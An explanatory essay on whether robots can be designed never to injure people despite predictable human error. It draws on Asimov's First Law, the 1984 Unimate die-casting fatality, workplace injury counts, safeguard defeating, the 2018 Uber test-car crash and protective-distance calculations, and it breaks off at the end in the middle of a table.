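# Can a safety rule require a robot never to injure people? Designing robots for predictable human error

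## Asimov's First Law and the basic terms of robot safety

Robot safety is the field of engineering and law that deals with the injuries robots can cause to people. Much of its difficulty comes from how people behave. Workers step over rails, forget to switch machines off and reach in to clear jams, and anyone who designs or runs a factory can predict that some of them will. One response is to design the robot so that it does not hurt people even when they do something careless or forbidden. Can a safety rule require this?

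The best-known rule against robots injuring people comes from the stories of the American writer Isaac Asimov, who gave his robots three laws. The First Law is: "A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ..." The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov formally stated the three laws in "Runaround", published in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding*. The First Law had appeared on its own ten months earlier, in "Liar!".

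The first half of the First Law, the no-injury clause, forbids a robot to injure anyone by its own action. The second half, the inaction clause, requires the robot to act when a person would otherwise come to harm. A robot can mostly obey the no-injury clause by keeping still, but doing so may break the inaction clause.

The plot of "Runaround" depends on the inaction clause. The philosopher Tom Sorell retells it in Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (2017). On Mercury, two men send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium. A toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy the robot, so it retreats, then turns back to follow the order once the danger recedes, and keeps circling. The men get Speedy out of this loop by putting themselves in danger and telling it that they will die without the selenium. Speedy was not going to injure them, so the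 no-injury clause alone would have left it circling. Asimov also saw that the inaction clause could cause trouble, and in a later story, "Little Lost Robot", engineers remove it.

### The law applied to tools

In *The Three Laws*, an essay for the computing magazine *Compute!*, Asimov (1981) called the laws obvious and argued that they apply to every tool people use. A knife, for example, has a handle because nobody would use one that cut off their fingers. It has a sharp edge, provided that is safe, and is made of material tough enough to survive the cutting. He had made a similar argument in 1964. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, he argued that people build safeguards into everything they make, from stairs to steam engines, and would do the same with robots.

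Popular restatements of this argument turn the First Law into the principle that a tool must not be unsafe to use, and add an exception that is not in the 1981 essay. Under this exception, people can still hurt themselves with a hammer or a screwdriver, but the cause is their own incompetence, not the tool's design.

The case for designing around human error disputes this exception for the user's incompetence. Asimov's own example, the knife, fits the exception poorly. Many knives have a guard between handle and blade because hands slip, and a cutler who could blame every slip on the user's incompetence would have no reason to fit one. Asimov closed the essay by saying that the laws are the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots, then added that human beings, sadly, are not always rational. He seems to have had in mind the people who would decide whether to build the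 laws in, but the people who walk about near the robots are no more rational.

### The law as an engineering ideal

Engineers have taken the First Law seriously even though it comes from fiction. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as thought experiments in design and traced some of their influence. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in 1958, attributed his fascination with robots to Asimov's *I, Robot* and later invited Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual. Haddadin's monograph *Towards Safe Robots* (2013) examines how robot impacts injure the human body. Its subtitle, "Approaching Asimov's 1st Law", implies progress toward the law rather than full compliance with it.

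In *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, Murashov, Hearl and Howard (2015), three officials at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), quoted the First Law, asked how well it had served workers so far, and answered "not sufficiently". Their main example was a death in June 2015 at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, where a robot gripped a contractor who was installing it and crushed his chest against a metal plate. They could not tell whether an engineering error or a human error had caused it. The cause makes no difference under the First Law, which has no exception for injuries that people bring on themselves.

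Layne (2023), a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 deaths in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. In 32 of them, the record described a robot hitting or crushing the person while moving under its own power, which the no-injury clause forbids. In 24, the record mentioned maintenance on the robot, often a small job such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Layne found the cases by searching written descriptions for words such as "robot", so the true number may be higher.

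Social Science Space (2025) complained that engineers misread Asimov as proof that a code of ethics can be hardwired into a robot, when he set up his rules to subvert them. The article uses the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's term "etcetera clause" to describe how the application of any rule depends on the context in which people use it.

### The basic terms, in one factory accident

On 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old operator at an American die-casting company entered the working area of a running robot, a Unimate, the make that Engelberger had pioneered. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a quench tank and put them into a trim press, in a 27-step cycle lasting about a minute. Its back end pinned the operator against a steel pole. The robot stalled against his body but kept pressing on his chest. A man at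 the next work station, who could not see him, heard an air hose hissing for ten to fifteen minutes before going to look. The rescuers struggled with the robot's hand-held controller, then freed the operator using one from another robot. He died five days later.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. Here the hazard was the moving back end of the robot together with the fixed pole behind the operator. The pole was a safety measure, since poles of this kind limit the swing of a robot's arm if the controls fail. NIOSH pointed out that they can also create a gap just large enough to trap a person.

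*Injury* is physical damage to a person's body. *Harm* is wider and can include pain, distress or loss, such as the loss the operator's family suffered. Asimov used "injure" in the no-injury clause and "harm" in the inaction clause, so the duty to act covers more kinds of damage than the prohibition. Engineering standards define harm differently. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is guidance from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards federations, for committees writing about safety. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

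*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. In Guide 51, that probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The die-casting cell was dangerous in all three respects. Fellow workers had seen the operator inside it before while the robot was running. The robot repeated its cycle about every minute, so anyone who stayed to clean the floor would be there for several cycles. The pole left him no room to step back, and nobody at the next station could see that he needed help. Yet nothing in the record suggests that his earlier visits had hurt him. A person can take a serious risk many times without injury, and so can learn little about it from his own experience.

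A *safeguard* is a device or function that protects people from a hazard. The cell had a safety rail with an interlocked gate, which has a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. But the rail left a 32-inch gap between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch gap between its far end and the trim press. A person could walk through the first gap, squeeze through the second or climb over the rail without triggering the switch. After the death, the employer closed the gaps with a fence.

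*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the designer and the employer have taken all their protective measures. The fence greatly reduced the risk but did not remove it, because it could not protect people who worked inside it. NIOSH noted in the same report that programmers had to work within the robot's reach while it was operating.

*Human error* is a departure from the procedure that the designer or employer expected, and it takes several forms. In a *slip*, the person intends the right action but does something else, such as pressing the button beside the hold button. In a *lapse*, the person forgets a step, such as putting the robot on hold before going in. In a *mistake*, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan rests on a false belief. In a *deliberate shortcut*, the person knowingly breaks procedure, usually to save time or trouble.

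The operator's death probably involved two of these. He had fifteen years' experience in die-casting and had finished a week-long robotics course three weeks earlier. Both the course and his colleagues had warned him not to enter the cell while the robot was running, so going in looks like a deliberate shortcut. He was carrying an air gun, and several workers thought he had gone in to clear scrap metal off the floor, though nobody knows for certain. He also seems to have made a mistake. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert about the same accident, observed that he was outside the arm's working zone when the back end caught him, and that he had apparently presumed the area was safe. The course had taught him the rule he broke, but it may not have corrected this mistaken belief.

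*Foreseeable misuse* is use that the designer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. Guide 51 includes the behaviour of all types of users, such as children and elderly people. The operator's entry was foreseeable by this definition, because the manufacturer's own course taught people not to do it, so the manufacturer must have predicted it. NIOSH still concluded in its accident report that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim", which is close to the incompetence exception for hammers and screwdrivers. Its recommendations, however, began with the fence, and the alert likewise put the design of the robot system ahead of training and supervision. An investigator can hold both that a man's conduct caused his death and that a better-designed cell would have prevented it.

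### Safety as tolerable risk

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and *tolerable risk* as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. In ordinary speech a safe machine is one that will not hurt anybody, which the guide calls a misunderstanding because all products include hazards and therefore leave some residual risk. The guide advises committees to avoid the word "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", in case readers take the label as a guarantee that nothing can go wrong.

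The tolerable level is a balance between the ideal of absolute safety, what is achievable, the demands on the product, and cost-effectiveness. Guide 51 calls for a review of that level when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable. The openings in the die-casting cell would be hard to defend on that basis, since ordinary fencing could close them. But requiring that no robot ever injure a programmer working within its reach might mean giving up that way of programming, or the robot itself.

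The First Law, read literally, allows no tolerable level of risk, and even Asimov's robots could not follow it that way. Clarke observed that a robot in the stories often cannot act without some risk to a human, so to be useful it must judge how far it can breach the laws while keeping the risk tolerable. In "Robbie", the first of the robot stories, the robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor without slowing down and knocks the breath out of her. The rescue does her a small physical harm, which the robot has to weigh against the danger from the tractor.

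### Three meanings of "require"

The question of whether a rule can require a robot never to injure people also depends on whom, or what, the rule binds.

A safety rule may bind the robot, as a constraint in its software. Asimov's laws are of this type. Clarke explains that in the stories, engineers build the laws into the circuits of the robot's brain, so the robot physically cannot break them. A constraint in a real robot can work only with what the robot can sense and compute. Apart from the switch on the gate, the Unimate's cell had no working device for detecting a person, so code forbidding the robot to injure anyone would have had nothing to act on.

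A rule may instead place a duty on the company that makes the robot or the employer that installs it. They can neglect this duty, or fulfil it by means that need no intelligence in the robot, such as a chain-link fence. The First Law imposes no such duty. Sorell points out in Robohub that a human cannot break Asimov's laws, because they are directed only at robots. On a strict reading, then, the die-casting company complied with the First Law by default, despite the gaps in its barrier. Partly for this reason, Murphy and Woods proposed alternative laws in *Beyond Asimov* that make people and robots share accountability.

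Or the rule may assign liability by settling who must pay compensation or face a penalty once someone is hurt. An absolute rule of this kind is easy to write. A legislature could make manufacturers pay for every injury their robots cause, even when the victim was careless, and manufacturers could comply fully while injuries continued. The prospect of paying might lead them to build safer robots, but the rule would not depend on anyone knowing how to build a harmless one. A software constraint against ever injuring people requires that knowledge, because it has to hold in every situation the robot meets, including those that a tired or hurried person creates.

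## Why designers should not rely on people following safety rules

An employer who wants to prevent injuries can change the robot and its surroundings, or tell people how to behave near them. Most employers do both. The argument from human error concerns which of the two should do most of the work:

1. People make errors, and training lowers the rate of error without bringing it to zero.
2. Designers can foresee the common errors.
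3. A change in the design protects everyone near the robot at every moment, while an instruction protects only the people who follow it, and only while they follow it.
4. So the design should carry the protection wherever it can.

Even a very low error rate produces many errors when people repeat a task often enough. Suppose a trained worker enters a robot's cell ten times a shift, 230 shifts a year, and forgets to put the robot on hold once in every thousand entries. The chance of at least one lapse during the year is 1 − 0.999^2300, or about 90%. If better training halves the error rate, the chance falls only to about 68%. These numbers are invented, and most lapses would hurt nobody. Still, a plant with fifty such workers should expect more than a hundred unprotected entries a year before the extra training and more than fifty after it. If opening the cell's gate stopped the robot automatically,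 nearly all of these entries would be harmless.

The errors also resemble one another. *Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* used network analysis to sort 303 accident reports into seven patterns, including unexpected activation, faulty commands and failures of communication between sensors. Cluster analysis always produces groups, so finding seven proves little by itself. But the groups are familiar, and a designer could check a new machine against the list.

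An instruction works only if the right person hears it, remembers it and chooses to obey it each time. A fence protects the foreman, the trainee and the visitor who has never heard the instruction in the same way.

In Mind Matters News' *The Three Laws of Robotics Have Failed the Robots*, Jonathan Bartlett turned the First Law into a rule that robot makers should recognise that humans make mistakes and build in safeguards against the preventable ones. "Preventable" limits his rule much as "wherever it can" limits the argument's conclusion. Both the rule and the conclusion are weaker than the First Law, because a designer can satisfy them and still leave some people exposed to injury.

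### The order of protective measures

Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, designers reduce risk in three steps and leave measures that depend on people following instructions until last. They first try to remove the hazard through the design itself, for example by closing a gap that could trap someone or choosing a weaker motor. They then add safeguards, such as fences and interlocked gates, against the hazards that remain. Finally, they use warnings, instructions and training to deal with the residual risk. Designers may not use a warning sign in place of a fence they could reasonably have fitted.

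In 1984, a robot in an American die-casting cell crushed an operator against a steel pole. The first step to prevent this would have been to remove the pole, the second to fence the cell on all sides, and the third to paint a line on the floor and teach people what it meant. Each step depends more on people than the one before. Once the pole is gone, nobody has to do anything to avoid being crushed against it. A fence works only if someone maintains it and nobody climbs it, and a painted line works only if everyone who comes near understands it and obeys it every time.

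Companies do not always follow this order. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) describes a Korean assembly line for phone camera modules where an operator worked less than two metres from a robot with no barrier between them. The company's risk assessment listed 27 hazards and called for immediate action on 20 of them, such as issuing protective equipment. The operator wore a helmet, goggles and earplugs. Such equipment may make an injury less severe, but it does not stop the robot from hitting the person, and it depends on the wearer remembering to put it on.

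### How the die-casting operator came to be inside the rail

Better training might not have been enough to save the operator who died in 1984. According to *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986), many at the plant considered him one of the most adept of its about 66 die-cast operators at working with its two robots. He had taken the manufacturer's course and received instruction on the job. The accident happened on a Saturday, at a time when employees were working six days a week and occasionally seven.

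Several workers thought the operator went in to clear scrap metal. Another employee usually did this cleaning while the robot was on hold, according to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a notice from the US public health agency that includes NIOSH. The operator's air hose was attached outside the robot's working area but could reach any part of the floor inside it, so he could have cleaned it without stopping production.

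CDC thought the worker's behaviour showed great confidence in his ability to work safely around a moving robot, which may have become overconfidence. He had nicknamed the robot "Robby". Sanderson and colleagues suggested that a worker who thinks of a robot as a teammate may pay less attention to its dangers, but the nickname was their only evidence that this had happened here.

The barrier consisted of two horizontal rails along two sides of the cell. CDC judged that it was probably less effective against people who meant to enter than against people who wandered in. Sanderson and colleagues likewise grouped railings with ropes, chains and painted lines, which warn people but do not stop them. The rails could therefore only warn this operator, who had already disregarded several instructions. The switch on the gate protected only people who came in through the gate, who were the most likely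 to be following the rules anyway.

Neither the operator nor the management had noticed the pinch point between the robot's back end and the pole. The company had bought the robot second-hand and fitted it into an existing production line. The pole was there to stop the arm if it moved erratically. Once the robot had trapped the operator, it kept pressing because its controller was still driving it through the programmed movement. Sanderson and colleagues noted that one American manufacturer had already developed a system that reversed a robot when it met an unexpected obstruction.

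The pole complicates the argument from human error because designers make errors too, and a bad design decision affects everyone all the time. A programmer working within the robot's reach with full permission could have been caught in the same gap.

NIOSH responded by recommending barriers with interlocked gates, backed up by light curtains or floor sensors in case someone crossed the barrier another way. It also asked for more clearance around moving parts, and for instruments that would let workers diagnose faults from outside the robot's reach. When someone had to work within reach, a second worker should stand ready to switch the robot off. NIOSH also recommended refresher courses for experienced workers, and warned supervisors that these workers may become complacent around automated equipment over time.

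NIOSH recommended barriers to keep people out of the gap at the pole, whereas Sanderson and colleagues advised against using such poles at all. Their advice fits the order of protective measures better, if the designer can limit the arm another way. But they also wanted supervisors to consider corrective action against anyone who entered without powering the robot down.

Sanderson and colleagues compared the case with four earlier deaths in Japan. One repairman had climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and another worker had climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third restarted a robot before he was completely clear of it. In the fourth case, somebody started a welding robot without realising that a colleague was within reach. All five victims were experienced and trained, and all had gone in to deal with something they thought needed fixing. In every case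 the robot struck from behind and crushed the person against other equipment. Sanderson and colleagues thought that future deaths might follow the same pattern. Five cases are a small sample, but they support the premise that designers can foresee the common errors.

The CDC called the 1984 death the first documented robot death in the United States, as did Sanderson and colleagues. But Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm struck a worker at a car plant and kept working. Nobody found the worker for 30 minutes.

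### What the accident counts show

Layne's later count of 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017 fits the pattern of people entering a robot's work area to fix something. Seventeen of the records described the kind of maintenance under way, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths. Only ten records mentioned a robot cell, cage or light curtain, though the descriptions were often too short to establish that the others had none.

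Severe nonfatal injuries are more common than deaths. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched the severe injury reports held by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. The 54 accidents involving stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 involving mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. A later paper, *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, cites OSHA data in which pinching or pinning is among the most frequent ways stationary robots injure people.

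Sanders and colleagues concluded from the tasks and failures described in the reports that workplaces need both guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. A system that detects only a whole person walking in could miss an operator who stands outside and reaches through. They also wanted designers to plan for what happens after contact, giving priority to preventing finger amputations.

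The largest and newest count is *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which searched the state insurer's records for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 resulting claims and found that 1,076 involved a robot. About 85% of these were minor, with seven days or fewer off work. One was for a death and six were for permanent total disability.

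Many of these injuries would have happened even if the robot had perfectly obeyed the First Law's no-injury clause. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or loading a machine, and a tenth from falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 claims, the robot was unpowered. In other claims, the robot injured a worker who was trying to make it safe. One employee reached under a driverless vehicle for its safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

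Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. In manufacturing, they fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards contributed. That is plausible because claims fell even though companies were installing more robots, but other changes in Ohio's factories could also have reduced claims.

#### Missing exposure rates

All these figures are limited because nobody recorded exposure, meaning how many people worked near robots and for how long. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. For the same reason, a buyer cannot use the counts of 54 accidents with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones to judge which type is safer.

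Without knowing how many hours people spent near robots, we can't tell how much more dangerous maintenance was than other work. Maintenance appears in the records of 24 of the 41 deaths Layne studied. If it made up a tenth of the hours people spent near robots, an hour of maintenance was about 13 times as deadly as an hour of other work. If it made up half, it was only 1.4 times as deadly. Accident rates are rare in the older literature too. Sanderson and colleagues quote a Swedish rate of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, but a rate per robot doesn't account for how many people worked near each one.

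#### Design faults recorded as human error

A second weakness is how investigators assign causes. Lee and colleagues studied 369 robot accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 and classed the direct cause of 237 of them as unsafe behaviour. In 148 of those cases, the largest group, people went to dangerous places or touched dangerous parts. Lee and colleagues attributed the unsafe behaviour to heavy workloads, haste, tight deadlines, night shifts and missing safety devices. They inferred many of these causes from accident summaries, so their analysis does not show how often each one contributed. But it does show that the label "unsafe behaviour" explains little about why an accident happened. The label would cover the die-casting operator's death, even though a fence might have prevented it.

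*Working Safely with Robot Workers* (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, 2016) cites a 1987 review of 32 robot incidents that attributed 20 to poor workplace design and 13 to human error. These add up to 33, so at least one incident had both causes. Probably many more did, since a person can make a fatal mistake only where the design allows it.

Few robot injuries seem to involve people entering a forbidden area. CDC cited two early surveys of nonfatal injuries, in which unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of cases in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. In both countries, the largest share of injuries happened while people were programming or repairing the robot as part of their job.

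A death in 2015 at a water-bottling company in Washington State shows how workers can end up being taught to work around a design choice. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a driverless forklift that stopped and sounded an alarm when it sensed an obstacle, then drove on automatically once the obstacle was gone. The manufacturer's instructions told workers to press the emergency stop before removing anything. A dock coordinator apparently tried to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without pressing it, while bending or kneeling where the sensor could not detect him. When the plastic came free, the raised forks came down and crushed him.

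The state investigators recommended that employers write the manufacturer's requirements into their procedures, train workers in them, and make spot checks. All of this would help, but workers would still have to remember the procedures when the machine has already stopped and looks safe. A designer could instead make the forklift stay still until somebody standing clear of it presses a restart button. The company would lose some time at every stop, including the many when nobody is near the forks.

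### Why workers bypass safeguards

A safeguard protects people only while it is in place, and workers often remove guards, tape down switches or disable protection in other ways. Safety engineers call this *defeating* a safeguard. The best evidence on how often it happens comes from Germany and covers industrial machines in general.

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) ran between 2020 and 2022. Its 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated on average that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in their companies. This total included 17.2% of machines where people had done so temporarily, for a particular task, and 10% where they had done so permanently, which also endangers people who do not know the protection is gone. The overall estimate for wood and metalworking companies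 was 39.6%.

These estimates come from people who chose to answer a questionnaire about defeating safeguards and who may have seen more of it than most. An earlier study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), combined a questionnaire for about a thousand experts with an examination of about 200 machines. DGUV gave the result as at least 37% of stationary machines, but *Machine safety* (2012), an article in the German safety standards newsletter KANBrief, gave it as about 37% of protective devices. One machine can have several devices, so the fall from 37% to 27% may partly reflect a change in what people were counting. Most of the later respondents did believe that the practice had declined over the previous ten years.

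People defeat safeguards mostly for practical reasons. In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents said this happened most often during troubleshooting and clearing faults, while just over half named setup and just over half named repair. Workers need to see the machine move during all these jobs, but they can't if opening the guard stops it. KANBrief often traced the problem to machines, both new and old, that had no safe way to do such work. A worker who tapes down a switch on such a machine is breaking a rule, but the designer has left no other way to do the job.

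Superiors and manufacturers also share responsibility. Half of DGUV's respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their company, and 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat one. Some manufacturers had delivered the machine with a spare part for defeating the safety switch. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected where superiors tolerated the practice at least in some circumstances, compared with 22.9% elsewhere.

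Defeated safeguards cause many accidents, if the experts are right. A quarter of the respondents knew of such an accident in a company where they worked or advised. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) reports that safety experts attribute about a quarter of all accidents on stationary machines to defeated safeguards. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French news item on the later survey, gives a figure of roughly 10,000 injuries a year.

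ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, has designers plan for people defeating the safeguard itself. Designers first consider what would tempt someone to defeat the interlock and try to remove the temptation, for instance by adding a mode in which the machine moves slowly with the guard open. Then they make the switch harder to bypass by hiding it, putting it out of reach, fixing it with screws that do not come out, or using a coded key so that a spare from the toolbox will not work. They remove the temptation first because a worker who cannot do the job with the guard working has a reason to look for a way round any switch.

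### Relying on a person to catch the machine's errors

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. In the factory cases, a machine was supposed to protect people from their own errors. Here the safeguard was an operator behind the wheel, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

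The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians outside crossings. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The operator was meant to make up for both the delay and the missing emergency braking.

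The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also blamed Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that usually works. The company had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings that showed whether operators were paying attention. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

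This error was as foreseeable as the die-casting operator's. A person watching a car drive itself correctly for hours has almost nothing to do, and NIOSH had warned factory supervisors in 1984 about complacency around automated equipment. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention. But it also removed the one-second delay and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and these two changes work even if the operator is looking at a phone.

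### Objections to the argument

Workers share responsibility for their own safety, and one objection to designing around their errors is that it treats them as if they did not. But the person who makes the error is often not the person who gets hurt. In the Japanese case with the welding robot, one worker's mistake killed another. Lee and colleagues attributed 13 of the Korean accidents to other people operating the robot unexpectedly, and Herzberg had no say in how the operator behaved. A designer who leaves protection to individual responsibility makes these victims depend on other people's. The objection is still partly right. Some duties have no technical replacement, since a determined worker with tools and a tolerant manager can remove any guard.

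Others worry that safeguards make people careless. Sanderson and colleagues reported that some European countries in the 1980s were moving toward less guarding, to avoid a false sense of security and encourage self-discipline, but gave no figures to show that this worked. The die-casting operator seems to have been overconfident even though his only safeguard was a rail. Murashov and colleagues suggest a more likely source of overconfidence, familiarity with the robot. People who have watched a robot repeat the same movements for weeks come to expect the same movement next, and step into the robot's path.

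How much carelessness matters also depends on the safeguard. A solid fence still protects a worker who grows careless behind it. Carelessness is much more dangerous when the protection works nearly all the time but fails without warning, as Uber's software did, because by then the person has stopped watching. So designers who expect people to relax around a safeguard should either make it reliable enough to justify that or make its failures obvious.

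Murashov and colleagues point out that stopping one robot on an assembly line can hold up production, which gives employers a financial reason to accept less than the highest level of safety. The Ohio claims cost $8.3 million over twenty years, or about $415,000 a year across all the employers the state insured, which on its own is too little to justify much new equipment. That figure leaves out most of the very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and everything the injured workers suffered beyond medical bills and part of their wages.

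Some protection is also cheap, like the fence that the die-casting company put up after the death. The objection does not apply to measures like that, but it holds where the remaining risk is small and the only way to remove it is to give up a useful machine. Whether that risk is tolerable is a judgement that designers cannot make just from knowing that people make errors.

Maintenance is the hardest problem for the argument, because fences protect people by keeping them away from the robot, and somebody has to go in to repair it. Designers can reduce how often people go in by using remote diagnosis and more reliable parts. For many of the remaining jobs, workers can use *lockout*, which means cutting the power and padlocking the switch so that nobody can restart the robot while they are inside. But lockout depends on people following a procedure, and it does not work for jobs that need the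 robot to move, such as programming it or finding out why it drops a part.

For those jobs, NIOSH recommended running the robot slowly enough for the worker to respond. Two years later, Sanderson and colleagues observed that nobody had established by experiment how slow was safe. A programmer standing next to a live robot has no fence for protection and may be looking at the part instead of the arm. To protect the programmer from an ordinary lapse of attention, the robot has to sense the person and stop in time, or move so gently that contact causes no injury.

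## Detecting people and stopping in time

The oldest way to obey the no-injury clause is to keep people away from moving machinery. An arm that never moves while anyone is within its reach cannot hit them, whatever mistakes they make. But it is hard to establish whether anyone is there, because sensors detect people indirectly. A gate switch detects an open gate, a light curtain detects a broken beam, and a camera system detects a pattern in an image. These signals usually match a person's presence, but people get hurt when they don't.

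### Fences and interlocked gates

A fence avoids much of the difficulty because it keeps people out without detecting them. *Robotics in the Workplace* (Hearl, Murashov and colleagues, 2021) describes guarded areas, where the robot shuts down whenever a worker enters, as the main approach to safety for powerful industrial robots.

The interlocked gate in the fence has to be set back from the robot, because the arm keeps moving briefly after the gate's switch opens. If the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in that time, so the gate must be more than 0.64 metres from anywhere the arm can reach. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards, sets out how to calculate such distances.

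If a worker enters the cell and a colleague closes the gate behind them, the switch returns to the state it was in when the cell was empty. Designers therefore usually make the robot wait until someone outside the cell who can see all of it presses a reset button. They can also put pressure mats or laser scanners inside to detect people.

An accident described in OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for the agency's inspectors, shows what can happen without a reset. A technician cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Dirt had presumably been blocking the beam, which has the same effect on the sensor as a person standing in it. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor correctly signalled that the beam was clear, and the robot resumed its programme and struck the technician. OSHA suggested insufficient safeguarding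 and a failure to consider lockout as causes.

Programmers have to work inside the fence with the robot powered on, so a speed limit and a switch protect them. OSHA gives the limit as 250 millimetres per second, slow enough for a person to step away. The switch, called an enabling device, has three positions, and the robot moves only while the programmer holds it in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a startled person may do either. The switch protects the programmer holding it much better than it protects a colleague standing behind the arm.

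### Slowing and stopping as someone approaches

Fences take up floor space and get in the way when a person and a robot have to work on the same part. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors replace the fence, and the robot slows or stops depending on how close people are. Hearl and colleagues give an early example, SafetyEYE, a multi-camera system that the German company Pilz launched in 2007. It slowed the robot when a worker approached and stopped it if the worker and robot got too close.

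In the simplest version that OSHA describes, the robot stops when anyone enters the monitored area and resumes when they leave. Many installations add an outer zone where a person's presence only slows the robot. A separate safety function must then check that the robot is moving slowly, because the slow-down command could fail.

A robot that has stopped for a person can keep its motors powered, which is called a *monitored standstill*. Any movement by the robot during the standstill triggers an immediate stop, much like an emergency stop. When the sensors find the area empty, the robot may restart without anyone pressing a button. This saves time and reduces wear, but it also means that nobody looks into the cell before the robot restarts. If the sensors stop detecting somebody crouching behind a workpiece, the robot starts moving again with that person inside.

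### The protective-distance formula

How far away must a person be when the robot begins to stop? ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share their workspace with people, answers with a sum, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sp is the protective separation distance.
- Sh is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops.
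- Sr is how far the robot travels while reacting, before it starts to brake.
- Ss is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is an allowance for reach, since a hand may be well ahead of the part of the body that the sensor detects.
- Zd and Zr are allowances for error in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

The error in measuring the robot's position is much smaller than the error in measuring the person's. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* treats the robot's error as negligible, typically 0.1 millimetres, because a robot measures its own joints. The person's position comes from an external scanner with limited resolution.

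Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The arm covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres while the system reacts and, if it brakes evenly, half of 1.0 × 0.3, or 0.15 metres, while stopping. The gap between them therefore shrinks by 0.89 metres before the arm stops. Adding 0.85 metres for the person's outstretched arm and 0.10 metres for measurement error roughly doubles the distance needed, to 1.84 metres.

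Most of the 0.89 metres is the distance the person travels, which the designer cannot control and often cannot measure. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), a system that does not measure the person's speed uses an assumed speed of 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s when the person is less than half a metre away. The table gives the distances, before allowances, for other speeds. In the last row, the slower arm also needs less time to brake.

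| Person | Robot arm | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.89 m |
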